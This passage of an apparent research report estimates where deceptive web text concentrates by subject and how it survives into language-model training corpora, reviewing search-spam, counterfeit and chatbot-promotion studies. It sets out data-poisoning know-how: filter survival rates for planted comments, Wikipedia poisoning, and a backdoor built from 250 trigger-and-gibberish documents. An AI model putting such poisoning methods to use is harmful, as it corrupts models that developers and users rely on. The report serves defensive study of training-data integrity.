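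| Category | Cost per click, 2011 | Revenue per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Finance & Insurance | $1.26 | $28.24 |
| Real Estate | $1.02 | $23.73 |
| Travel | $0.88 | $21.10 |
| Health | $0.85 | $20.53 |
| Computers & Electronics | $0.61 | $16.02 |
| Science | $0.40 | $12.07 |
| News & Current Events | $0.39 | $11.88 |
| Entertainment | $0.34 | $10.94 |
| Games | $0.32 | $10.57 |

The naive prediction is that training text about finance and property is the most corrupted, text about travel and health somewhat less so, and text about science, news and games fairly clean. A click on a finance ad cost 3.2 times as much as one on a news ad, but a visit to a finance page was worth only 2.4 times as much as one to a news page, because the equation assumes the same banner and affiliate income in every subject. Across all 27 categories, a visit in the most valuable category was worth 3.5 times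 one in the least valuable, a small range compared with the 55-fold difference between fake antivirus software and ads. A subject with cheap ads could therefore attract a lot of deception if it is well suited to fraud, and ranking subjects by cost per click would not reveal this.

Averages also hide large differences within a category. At GlavMed, erectile dysfunction and related products brought in 75 per cent of drug revenue, while heart medicines brought in 1.1 per cent. The average price of a health ad, 85 cents a click, is therefore probably a poor guide to how corrupted the text on either subject is.

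Prices have risen a great deal since 2011. PPC Land's *Google Ads CPL drops for first time since 2020* (2026) gives an average of $5.42 a click, up from $5.26 the year before. These averages come from advertising campaigns in an industry survey, whereas Moore and colleagues used Google's price estimates for search terms, so only the ranking of subjects by price is worth comparing.

That order has only partly held. Clicks on arts and entertainment ads are still cheap, at $1.63 in the 2026 survey, according to Mega Digital's *Google Ads Benchmarks 2026*. Travel had the fourth-highest price of the 27 categories in 2011, but Search Engine Land lists it among the cheapest in 2025, at $2 to $3. Legal services had the most expensive clicks in 2025, at $8.58, but the 2011 list has no separate category for them.

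Finance is harder to place because the published figures conflict. Search Engine Land puts its cost per click above $7 in 2025, while RockingWeb, a less established site, gives $3.46 in *Google Ads Benchmarks by Industry 2025*. The cost per enquiry should roughly equal the cost per click divided by the share of clicks that lead to an enquiry. Both sources put that share at 2.55 per cent for finance, and RockingWeb's cost of $83.93 per enquiry would then imply about $2 a click. The lower figure therefore looks more plausible, and it would make finance cheaper than the average subject. Finance's top place in the naive ranking may be out of date.

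### Payoffs that cost per click misses

Current ad price lists cover the products and services that advertisers sell, and many subject areas have none. WordStream's *2026 Google Ads Benchmarks* has no category for news, politics, science or gambling. The 2011 list includes news, near the bottom, but estimating the payoff from political influence would require a different figure, such as how much governments spend on influence campaigns.

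Some schemes make money without selling anything to the reader. Kanich and colleagues describe spammers who buy shares in an obscure company, send messages praising it, and profit when the price rises. The payoff depends on how many shares they hold and how far the price moves, and advertising prices don't reflect either.

A page can also earn money by changing what a chatbot recommends. Marketing firms now sell help with appearing in chatbots' answers, often under the name "generative engine optimisation". Much of this work may be honest, but people who plant false reviews can profit in the same way. Suppose people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions about choosing a broker, and planted pages make it recommend one firm in an extra 1 per cent of its answers. If 2 per cent of the people who get those answers open an account worth $200 to the firm, the pages earn it 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × $200,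 or $4,000. The pages could earn this even if nobody visited them, but the original formula would then value them at nothing. For this kind of deception, the first term should count the answers that the pages change.

In the research that Moore and colleagues used, 98.9 per cent of users clicked only on the first page of search results, so a spam page that ranked fiftieth was nearly worthless. Such a page may still enter a training corpus, where its search ranking doesn't matter. Someone trying to influence a model through its training data therefore has more reason to publish many obscure pages than someone trying to win clicks.

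### When writing costs almost nothing

Language models have also lowered the cost of producing an article. If a hired writer charges $10, a finance article would need 354 visits to cover that cost at the 2011 rates in the table, and a news article would need 841, so a spammer with limited traffic would choose finance. If a model can write either article for one cent, both break even on the first visit, and the spammer no longer has much reason to avoid news because of its lower ad prices.

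The growth of machine-written sites is consistent with this. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts AI content farms. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* describes these as sites with a significant share of undisclosed AI-generated text and a layout that suggests human authors. The first count found 49, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. Some published hundreds of articles a day, and their topics included entertainment, politics, finance and health. By March 2026 the count had reached 3,006, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues. NewsGuard says the number more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since the company now uses software to find candidates for its analysts to check.

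More pages don't create more readers, however. If ten times as many sites compete for the same searches, the average site gets a tenth as many visits, and its owner still has to find links or hacked pages to rank at all. As writing gets cheaper, the amount of spam text is therefore likely to grow much faster than the profit from it, and estimates of a subject's spam based on past revenue would be too low.

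Honest writing has also become cheaper to produce. UTS (2026), a page from the University of Technology Sydney, describes a study in which the search-optimisation company Graphite ran 65,000 English-language articles through AI detectors and classed 52 per cent as mostly machine-written. A repeat in early 2026 with an additional detector gave 50 per cent. Many of the machine-written articles may be accurate. If lower costs multiply the numbers of honest and deceptive pages equally, the corruption rate stays the same.

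High ad prices can also attract both honest and dishonest sites, because an honest site about loans earns as much from a click as a dishonest one. If expensive clicks double the number of both spam pages and honest pages, the share of spam doesn't change. The corruption rate should depend on how much more deception pays than honesty in the same subject, but cost per click measures only what a visitor is worth to either kind of site. Strong competition from honest sites could even push spam out of the most valuable search results. Moore and colleagues offer this as one explanation for finding fewer ad-filled sites where ad prices were higher.

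## Testing the estimate against search-spam measurements

If people deceive where it pays best, the searches that earn the most money should return the most spam. Researchers have tested this several times since 2006, with conflicting results. Search engines have already ranked and filtered their results, which makes them an imperfect stand-in for training text, but most measurements comparing spam with money come from search results.

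### More cloaking in lucrative searches

*Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability*, by Microsoft researchers Chellapilla and Chickering, compared lucrative searches with popular ones. They took the 5,000 most frequent MSN Search queries over a month and the 5,000 that brought in the most advertising revenue on a single day. Only 826 queries were on both lists. For each query, they collected the top 200 results from each of Google, MSN Search and Ask.com, which gave 3 million results per list before they removed duplicates. The paper appeared in the workshop proceedings *Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (eds. Davison, Najork and Converse, 2006).

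To find cloaking, they downloaded each page once posing as MSN's crawler and once posing as an ordinary browser. Between 70 and 75 per cent of pages were identical both times, and about 14 per cent more had the same words. The remaining 12 per cent were suspicious, but an honest news page also changes between visits. They therefore downloaded these pages twice more and scored each by dividing the difference between the crawler's and the browser's copies by the difference between copies of the same kind. Any cut-off above zero would have missed some spam, so they counted every page whose crawler and browser copies differed both times.

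These suspects made up 9.8 per cent of results for the lucrative queries and 8.2 per cent for the popular ones. Chellapilla and Chickering labelled 2,000 of them from each list by hand, and found that 98.5 per cent were spam for the lucrative queries and 73.1 per cent for the popular ones. Multiplying the share of suspects by the share that were spam gives cloaking spam in 9.66 per cent of lucrative results and 5.99 per cent of popular results.

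Lucrative searches returned 1.6 times as much cloaking spam. Suspicious pages were only 1.2 times as common in their results, so most of the gap came from a larger share of suspicious pages being spam. The averages also don't show how concentrated the spam was. The 100 most affected queries on a list had about ten times as much cloaking in their results as the other 4,900.

This modestly supports the payoff hypothesis. Both lists came from the busiest or best-paid searches, so the comparison leaves out subjects that earn almost nothing. It also covers only one spamming technique, cloaking. Chellapilla and Chickering believed that non-monetary motives for spam were secondary and less widespread. They mentioned one exception, "Google bombers", who link to a page using insulting words so that it ranks for the insult. Their experiment didn't test this belief because they didn't investigate why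 people cloaked pages.

### Less spam where advertising costs more

Five years later Moore and colleagues found the opposite. In their nine months of searches for trending terms, they recorded the price of an ad for each term and looked for malware (malicious software) as well as ad-filled sites. Malware appeared in the results for 30 per cent of terms whose ads cost less than 10 cents a click, but for 8.8 per cent of those whose ads cost more than a dollar.

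Terms with cheap ads also tend to be obscure, and obscure terms attracted more malware, so Moore and colleagues used a statistical regression to separate the effects of price and popularity. Among equally popular terms, each extra dollar in ad price cut the odds of finding malware by 40 per cent. A term with a 20 per cent chance of malware (odds of 1 to 4) would have a 13 per cent chance if its ads cost a dollar more. Each doubling of a term's popularity cut the odds by 11 per cent.

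Sellers of fake antivirus software gain nothing from a high ad price, so the malware figures are weak evidence about payoff. Ad-filled sites are a better test because advertising is their only source of income, but they also became rarer as ad prices rose. Among search terms with any ad-filled sites in the top ten results, these sites held about 10 per cent of the places for the terms with the lowest ad prices and 6 per cent for those with the highest. In the regression, the estimated share of ad-filled sites fell by 0.9 percentage points for each extra dollar in ad price, compared with an average of 6.6 per cent.

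The standard errors, which measure how uncertain each estimate is, are identical in the ad-filled and malware regressions. For ad price, the standard error is 0.091, ten times the coefficient, which is incompatible with the reported significance of p < 0.001. Someone probably copied the figures from one table to the other, so the precision of the estimate is unknown.

The breakdown by subject tests the cost-per-click ranking more directly. The table lists the nine categories in that ranking, most expensive first.

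| Category | Terms with malware in results | Ad-filled share of top ten results |
|---|---|---|
| Finance & Insurance | 20.2% | 5.6% |
| Real Estate | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Travel | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| Health | 14.1% | 5.9% |
| Computers & Electronics | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Science | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| News & Current Events | 19.7% | 7.0% |
| Entertainment | 18.6% | 6.4% |
| Games | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| Average | 18.4% | 6.6% |

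For ad-filled sites, the naive prediction was nearly the opposite of what was measured. Finance and health were below average, news was above average, and science had the highest share of all 27 categories. Finance was slightly above average for malware, however, so a subject can have relatively little of one kind of abuse but not of another. The correlation with ad price is about −0.3 for ad-filled sites and −0.4 for malware, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. With so few categories, the correlation for ad-filled sites could easily be chance. Moore and colleagues stressed that every category was a target and that the culprits didn't seem to specialise.

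### Spam by subject in 2006

Wang and colleagues had already found little spam in finance in their 2006 searches. To learn which subjects spammers targeted, they collected 1.1 million phrases from the text of links on forums that spammers had flooded. Of the 100 most common phrases, 74 concerned drugs, 16 ringtones and 10 gambling. They then chose ten subjects, took 100 phrases from each, and measured how many of the top 50 results on three search engines led to spam pages that fetched their content from known spammers' sites.

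| Subject | Spam share of top 50 results |
|---|---|
| Drugs | 30.8% |
| Ringtones | 27.5% |
| Adult | 14.2% |
| Music | 9.7% |
| Gambling | 8.9% |
| Travel | 7.8% |
| Accessories | 7.6% |
| Furniture | 3.9% |
| Cars | 3.3% |
| Money | 2.7% |

The "money" category came last. It covered car insurance, debt consolidation and mortgages, for which advertisers were paying a great deal. Wang and colleagues also tested the 5,000 keywords on which advertisers bid most often. Even the 1,000 most heavily spammed of these averaged only 5.8 per cent spam, compared with 11.6 per cent for the spammers' own phrases. Part of the difference may have arisen because one of the search engines began removing spam between the two measurements.

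The forum phrases are a rough measure of what spammers attempted rather than where they succeeded, and no financial phrase made the top 100. Spammers may have avoided finance because they expected to fail there, or the collection could be skewed because it grew from 323 keywords that the researchers had compiled partly from users' complaints. Either way, advertisers' interest in a subject poorly predicted spammers' interest in it.

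### Counterfeit goods and the price of a fake

Price predicted abuse much better in a study of counterfeit goods. In *The E-Commerce Market for “Lemons”*, Wadleigh, Drew and Moore (2015) paired each of 25 brands with nine search terms, ranging from innocent ones such as "buy online" to ones such as "replica" that indicate the shopper wants a fake. In January 2014 they collected up to 100 Google results for each of the 225 queries. They then identified sites selling fakes with a classifier trained on 602 hand-labelled pages, which was right about 86 per cent of the time.

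It judged that 32 per cent of the results led to fakes. The share was 39 per cent for complicit searches and 20 per cent for innocent ones, so shoppers with no interest in a fake often came across one. The share varied even more by brand, from 7.4 per cent for Coach handbags to 49.4 per cent for Bvlgari. The eight brands with the highest shares all sell watches, and a fake luxury watch can cost thousands of dollars.

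Wadleigh and colleagues fitted a regression across the 25 brands. Each doubling of the average asking price for a brand's fakes was associated with a rise of 2.88 percentage points in the share of search results that led to fakes. A brand whose fakes cost $3,000 would therefore have an expected share about 14 points higher than one whose fakes cost $100. Brands that actively enforced their copyright had a share 8.59 points lower. The regression also included the brand's popularity and the weekly turnover of its search results, neither of which had a clear effect. Together, the four factors accounted for 65 per cent of the variation.

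The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's p-values suggest. A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. It is calculated from the estimate divided by its standard error, which is 2.88/1.11, or 2.6, for price and 8.59/4.02, or 2.1, for enforcement. With 25 brands and five fitted quantities, there are 20 degrees of freedom, so the p-values should be about 0.017 and 0.045. The paper gives 0.00087 and 0.002245, each about a twentieth as large. The corrected values are still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the plausible range for enforcement runs from almost no effect to a reduction of 17 points.

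The effect of price is also hard to separate from the other differences between watches and trainers. None of the eight watch sellers at the top counted as an active enforcer, which the study defined as a brand with more than 25 takedown requests in a public database. Wadleigh and colleagues chose that cut-off after looking at the data, and they caution that the requests may only be a sign of other efforts to stop counterfeiters. UGG, for example, counted as inactive because it had ten requests, yet *Search + Seizure*, by Wang, Der and colleagues, found that it was going to court about every two weeks to seize counterfeiters' sites.

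*Search + Seizure* (2014) also gives reason to doubt that expensive fakes attract more deception of search engines. Over eight months that overlapped with the other study, Wang, Der and colleagues checked Google's top 100 results daily for 16 groups of products and counted only results that used cloaking to lead people to counterfeit shops. These made up at most about 7 per cent of results for watches, but reached 37 per cent for Beats by Dre headphones and 42 per cent for the clothing brand Moncler. The two studies used different search terms, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Many watch sellers may also have offered replicas openly, and a site that sells a replica to someone who searched for "replica" has deceived that buyer very little.

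### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from comparing prices that represent different people's earnings. Both honest and dishonest sites earn money from expensive clicks, but only people who sell fakes earn the price of a fake Hublot. The price of the fake therefore measures the extra reward for dishonesty, which is closer to the quantity the payoff hypothesis depends on.

Payoff also influences how many people try to get a deceptive page into the results, but how many succeed depends on honest competition and the search engine's defences. A new spam page about mortgages has to outrank banks and established comparison sites with years of incoming links. A spam page about a singer who became famous this morning faces less competition because few good pages about the singer exist yet. Besides competition, Moore and colleagues suggested that search engines may be better at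 removing ad-filled sites from the results for expensive terms, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

The measured spam rate also depends on how many results a study covers. Suppose honest lenders fill the top ten results for a mortgage search and 20 of the next 190 are spam. For the new singer, suppose 3 of the top ten and 5 of the next 190 are spam. A study of the top ten would find no spam for mortgages and 30 per cent for the singer, whereas a study of the top 200 would find 10 per cent for mortgages and 4 per cent for the singer. Chellapilla and Chickering counted the top 200, and the ad-filled regression used the top ten.

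Depth probably isn't the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues reweighted their 2006 figures towards spam near the top of the list, the differences between subjects hardly changed, and finance had little spam throughout the top 50. The studies also compared different kinds of queries. The Microsoft study compared lucrative queries with other very popular ones, while many of the cheap terms in the 2011 study were obscure phrases that had been popular for only a few days, so that study was largely comparing high-traffic searches with low-traffic ones.

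Spammers can also get around strong competition by using an honest site's ranking, so strong honest sites in a subject can help them. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make advertisements for illicit goods appear in search results under a reputable site's name, without having to keep breaking into the site. The study found that spammers had exploited tens of thousands of high-ranking sites and reached all four search engines it examined, especially Google and Bing.

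### How much a search engine can change

A defender can quickly alter these measurements, as Google did with its ranking change of 24 February 2011. Moore and colleagues found that ad-filled sites made up 3.1 per cent of Google's top ten results for trending terms from July 2010 until the change was announced. A month later the share had settled at 0.47 per cent, a fall of 85 per cent, although nothing suggests that advertising prices had fallen by a similar amount.

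Google's new ranking may not explain the whole drop in its share. The share in Yahoo's top ten also fell, from 2.0 to 0.56 per cent, although Google's change didn't apply there. If Google's share would have fallen by the same 72 per cent without the new ranking, it would have ended at about 0.87 per cent. But Yahoo is a poor control, because some owners may have abandoned their sites after losing their visitors from Google, and those sites would then have disappeared from Yahoo as well.

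The results for visits differ slightly from those for rankings, because a few popular searches account for many visits. Estimated visits from Google to ad-filled sites fell by 47 per cent, while those from Yahoo and Bing rose by 11 per cent. Google also had a financial reason to be lenient, since 81 per cent of the ad-filled sites carried its ads. Visits from Google to the sites with its ads fell by 41 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for sites that used other advertising companies. Moore and colleagues doubted that this was favouritism, partly because Google had little revenue to lose and the sites with its ads lost far more visits in absolute terms.

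Defences can also be deliberately stricter in some subjects. Google's guidelines require the people who rate its search results to hold pages to a higher standard on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which could affect a reader's health, finances or safety. Google uses these ratings to judge whether a change to its ranking system is an improvement, though they don't directly affect a page's rank. If the stricter standard works as intended, health and finance results should contain less deception than we would expect from the amount of money in those subjects.

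Some spam detectors could have a similar effect without anyone choosing subjects. *Web Spam Detection via Commercial Intent Analysis* (Benczúr, Bíró and colleagues, 2007) proposed commercial intent as a signal for finding spam. A detector using this signal would presumably be more likely to flag a page about loans than one about glaciers. It would then remove more spam from the subjects where spam is most profitable, and probably more honest pages too.

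### Seizing counterfeit sellers' sites

Brand owners have also used the courts against counterfeit shops. A judge can transfer a shop's web address to the brand, which replaces the shop with a legal notice. Wang, Der and colleagues counted almost 40,000 addresses that two firms had seized for brands between February 2012 and July 2014. But only 290 (3.9 per cent) of the 7,484 counterfeit shops they saw in search results were seized during their eight months of monitoring.

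A counterfeiter can buy a new address for a few dollars and have it rank within a day, while serving the legal papers to seize it can cost 50 to 100 times as much and take weeks. Brands therefore tend to combine hundreds or thousands of addresses into one case. In July 2014 a court seized one shop that sold fake Chanel bags, but its owners had already moved the business to a second address. Wadleigh and colleagues found similar turnover in search results, with about 32 counterfeit sites per brand entering and about 32 leaving in an average week. Many of the new sites copied the look of sites that had gone.

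Demotion in the search results seems to have hurt more. One large campaign, which the researchers called KEY, lost most of its places in Google's top 100 in December 2013. Orders at its shops slowed soon afterwards, and the shops later stopped processing payments, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the campaign had given up. Another campaign had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady. So lower-ranked results can be worth more to a seller than studies of clicks suggest, and demoting a page from fifth place to fiftieth may not be enough to deter its owner.

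Google's other measure, a warning that a site may have been hacked, appeared on only 2.5 per cent of the poisoned results. Where the researchers could estimate how long the warning took to appear, the average delay was between 13 and 32 days. The estimate is a range because some sites dropped out of the results for a while before reappearing with the warning.

### Paid articles aimed at chatbots

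A more recent measurement comes from China, where firms publish promotional articles for chatbots to find and cite. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, ordered two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts published them. They then searched three content platforms for the names of other clients those accounts had mentioned, found more accounts promoting the same clients, and repeated the process. The 1,985 accounts they analysed in the resulting network had published 466,357 apparent promotional articles.

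Among articles for lesser-known clients, 36 per cent promoted consumer goods, 17 per cent health products, 14 per cent financial services, 13 per cent beauty and 13 per cent education. Ordinary commerce made up 96 per cent of these articles. In earlier studies of Chinese search spam, it made up a fifth at most, and most of the rest was gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies. So once people could pay to influence chatbots' answers, ordinary businesses bought much of a service that had previously served illicit ones.

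These percentages describe the network's customers, not how much of each subject is corrupted. If health products account for 17 per cent of paid articles but 30 per cent of everything on the platforms, health articles are less likely than average to be paid for. An undisclosed advertisement can also be accurate. The labels are uncertain too, since a human annotator agreed with them on 89 per cent of 153 articles, only moderately better than chance.

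Tang and colleagues asked nine AI assistants the kinds of questions that the articles were written to answer. Of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, between 4.5 and 20 per cent came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed a page to it. The accounts on the main platform had a median of nine followers, so hardly anyone was reading them directly. Audience size, on which the older revenue estimates depend, would have been almost useless for predicting this activity.

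### Payoff net of defence and competition

The search evidence supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which the reward for deception counts only to the extent that a deceptive page can collect it. For a page that depends on search visitors,

net payoff = chance of ranking × earnings if it ranks − production cost − expected penalty

Strong honest competition and good defences both lower a spam page's chance of ranking in search results. The estimate should use what a deceiver could earn, such as the margin on a counterfeit, and not just the price of an ad. In an invented example, a spam page about mortgages would earn $200 if it ranked but has a 2 per cent chance of ranking, while a page about a new singer would earn $20 and has a 40 per cent chance. If each page costs $5 to produce and neither risks a penalty, the mortgage page loses $1 on average and the singer's page makes $3.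 An estimate based on earnings alone would wrongly put mortgages first.

By this estimate, mainstream insurance and mortgages move down the list of subjects likely to be corrupted, because reputable firms compete hard for the same searches. Counterfeits and prescription drugs sold without a prescription move up, because reputable firms won't supply them. Short-lived news topics and obscure subjects also move up, even though advertising on them is cheap. Cheap machine-written text weakens all of these distinctions. If a page costs one cent to produce instead of $5, the mortgage page makes an average profit of $3.99 and becomes worth publishing too.

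This predictor fits the studies partly because it was built to explain them, so that fit does not test it. It also has more adjustable parts than a list of ad prices, so someone could explain almost any result afterwards by claiming that competition was strong or defences were weak. A fair test would specify in advance how to measure each part. An auditor could measure competition by how many established institutions appear in the top results, defence by how quickly known spam disappears, and earnings by what dishonest sellers charge. The auditor would then rank the subjects by expected corruption before examining any training text.

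### Pages that never rank

A low spam rate in search results doesn't guarantee a low rate in a crawl, because search results show only the pages that managed to rank. Suppose a spammer publishes 1,000 pages about mortgages and ten of them rank. A study of search results can find at most those ten, while a crawler that follows links may collect hundreds of the others. Competition from honest sites keeps spam out of the rankings, but it reduces the amount in a crawl only if it leads spammers to publish less.

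Defences have the same limitation. A crawler can still save a page that Google has demoted. Seizing a counterfeit shop usually leaves up the pages that sent people there, many of which sit on hacked sites. Wang, Der and colleagues counted 27,008 sites with such pages, more than three for every shop. Many of the pages hid the shop behind a script and returned the same keyword-stuffed text to every visitor, so a crawler that doesn't run scripts would save only that text.

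Search measurements can also overstate how much of a crawl is spam. In their 2006 searches, Wang and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the Blogspot addresses were spam, but they had searched for terms that spammers were known to target. Most Blogspot pages may have been harmless diaries that never matched such a search. Search studies also give each query equal weight regardless of how many pages exist on its subject, whereas a crawl contains whatever pages the crawler happened to reach.

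Samples taken directly from a crawl avoid these problems, but the early ones weren't designed to compare subjects. Ntoulas and colleagues reported their 13.8 per cent spam rate for a crawl as a whole and broke it down by type of web address, which is only loosely related to subject. Another team, in a paper from the proceedings edited by Davison and colleagues, labelled more than 5,000 British sites and classed 16 per cent of them as spam. To find enough examples, the team had searched for sites with words such as "mortgage", "casino" and "cheap" in their names. Comparing subjects in that collection would therefore partly reproduce the researchers' expectations about where spam would be.

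## From a false page to a changed model

After a crawler saves a deceptive page, the page must pass through text extraction and filtering before it can affect a language model. The training set must also contain enough similar text to change what the model learns. Researchers have measured both steps, but mostly in separate experiments and on models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Planted comments on the way into a corpus

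The most complete measurement of planted text's survival covers public comments under articles and blog posts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, introduced HalfLife, a method that multiplies the chances of planted text getting past each stage between a web page and a finished training set. They used saved pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced the existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3.

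| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the test for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The three filtering stages together let through 5.5 per cent of the pages that reach them. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

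The first figure is probably too high. It is the share of 181,857 pages that showed signs of a comment system, and some of those may not publish a stranger's comment. In a separate tally by the same team, at most 23 per cent of pages with comments let people post without an account. If only those pages published the comment, the final figure would be about 0.03 per cent instead of 0.13, and moderation would reduce it further.

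Most of the losses during filtering have little to do with deception. The filters score whole pages, so they keep or remove a comment along with the article above it. The English test removes three-fifths of the pages that reach it because Common Crawl covers many languages. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2 per cent passed all the filters, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference in the pass rate for pages with planted text.

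A comparison with Olmo 3's own figures supports the same conclusion. After the rules and the English test, its developers kept 15.4 per cent of all their documents, while 11.6 per cent of the pages with planted comments passed. The comparison is rough because the snapshots differ, but it suggests that the ratio s/h in the corruption-rate formula is about three-quarters at this point, which would barely change the proportion of adversarial text.

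The team also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase survival. The comments already survived well without revision. A page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent. This gives a sense of scale, but the first figure is a percentage of crawled pages and the second is a percentage of documents in a finished corpus. For the first figure, Graf and colleagues also assume that somebody tries to post on every page in the crawl. Each affected document would contain only a few dozen planted words, so the share of planted tokens would be far lower than the share of affected documents.

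The best-known earlier estimate concerns Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an edit which is live when somebody copies the encyclopedia for reuse stays in that copy, even if editors soon remove it from the site. They estimated conservatively that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia this way. They also showed that people could buy lapsed web addresses that published datasets still pointed to. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) combined the 6.5 per cent with Wikipedia's 4.3 per cent share of an earlier Olmo training set, and concluded that tampering with Wikipedia alone could corrupt up to 0.27 per cent of that set. Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of documents in Dolma 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004 per cent. The 4.3 per cent share counts tokens and the 0.067 per cent share counts documents,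 but much of the gap comes from differences in how the developers of each corpus handled Wikipedia.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Advertising pays for much of the deceptive web, but the advertisements themselves leave almost no text in scraped pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93 per cent were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them. They found no text advertisements. When they opened 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three-quarters of them held an embedded page that a scraper cannot read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser.

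The test left out sponsored articles and affiliate links, which are part of the page and enter a crawl like any other text. So the filler that the owner of an ad-filled site wrote to attract visitors enters a corpus, but an advertiser's own claims enter only if somebody publishes them as an article.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training. This removes junk much more reliably than it removes deceptive claims. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of text in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of the documents, a trigger phrase in 6.7 per cent, and claims that one product or company was better than another in 65.3 per cent. If that last rate held for all planted comments, rewriting would lower the overall inclusion rate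 only from 0.13 to about 0.09 per cent, and the surviving claims would be better written.

### Why survival differs between subjects

HalfLife gives an average over the whole crawl, and individual subject areas probably lie well above or below it, partly because Common Crawl favors well-connected sites. This helps subjects that universities, governments and large publishers write about, but it helps a comment planted under a popular article as much as the article itself. How much this changes survival from one subject to another is unknown.

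The effect of sites turning crawlers away is easier to estimate, at least for news. A site's owner can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, although crawlers can ignore it. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. By May 2025, 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. For Common Crawl's crawler, the figures rose from 4.8 and 1.0 per cent in September 2023 to 48.3 and 3.1 per cent in May 2025, so nearly all of that gap opened in under two years.

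Suppose that 10 of every 100 news pages on some event come from misinformation sites, that sites which bar the crawler have as many pages on average as those that don't, and that the crawler complies. About 46.5 of the 90 reputable pages and 9.7 of the 10 from misinformation sites would remain. Misinformation sites would then account for 17 per cent of the pages collected, up from 10 per cent of those published, even though nobody had published any more false pages.

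The real effect could be smaller. Some sites refuse a crawler's requests without mentioning it in robots.txt, and when Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues visited under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused them. They did not run this test under the name of Common Crawl's crawler. Older snapshots still contain articles from before the blocking began, so a corpus that draws on a decade of crawls would lose little of the reputable coverage of a 2016 election but perhaps half of the coverage of a 2025 one. The study did not measure medical and financial sites, which may block crawlers at quite different rates.

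Quality classifiers are a third source of differences. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, describes the usual method. Developers collect text they consider good, train a small model to tell it from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that most resemble it. The candidates for good text included Wikipedia and well-rated forum discussions. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that such filters help mainly by discarding the worst pages. That would explain how a corpus can lose most of its keyword-stuffed pages and keep its well-written false ones.

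Style alone can decide whether a page passes a quality filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 per cent of the pages rose from a score of 2 or lower to pass a threshold of 3. They didn't compare true pages with false ones, but there is no obvious reason a false page would gain less.

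Part of the problem is the labels that such classifiers learn from. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a language model following the same instructions did. Most of those pages were chosen because rewriting had changed their scores a lot.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also compared 26 subjects. Science scored among the highest, and rewriting raised the average score in every subject. A single threshold for the whole corpus therefore keeps a larger share of science than of subjects that people discuss informally. Olmo 3's developers avoid this by ranking pages within each topic, but differences inside a topic still affect which pages are kept. If a topic's honest pages are mostly hobbyists' forum posts and its deceptive ones are sellers' polished articles, a filter that favors polished writing will raise the share of deception.

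### Why 250 documents can be enough for a hidden trigger

The amount of surviving text needed to change a model depends on what the text is meant to do. The lowest figure comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each training set. Each planted document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish, to teach the model to produce nonsense after the phrase.

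With 250 documents this worked at every model size, while 100 were too few. In these experiments, success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for them the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of all tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to corrupt.

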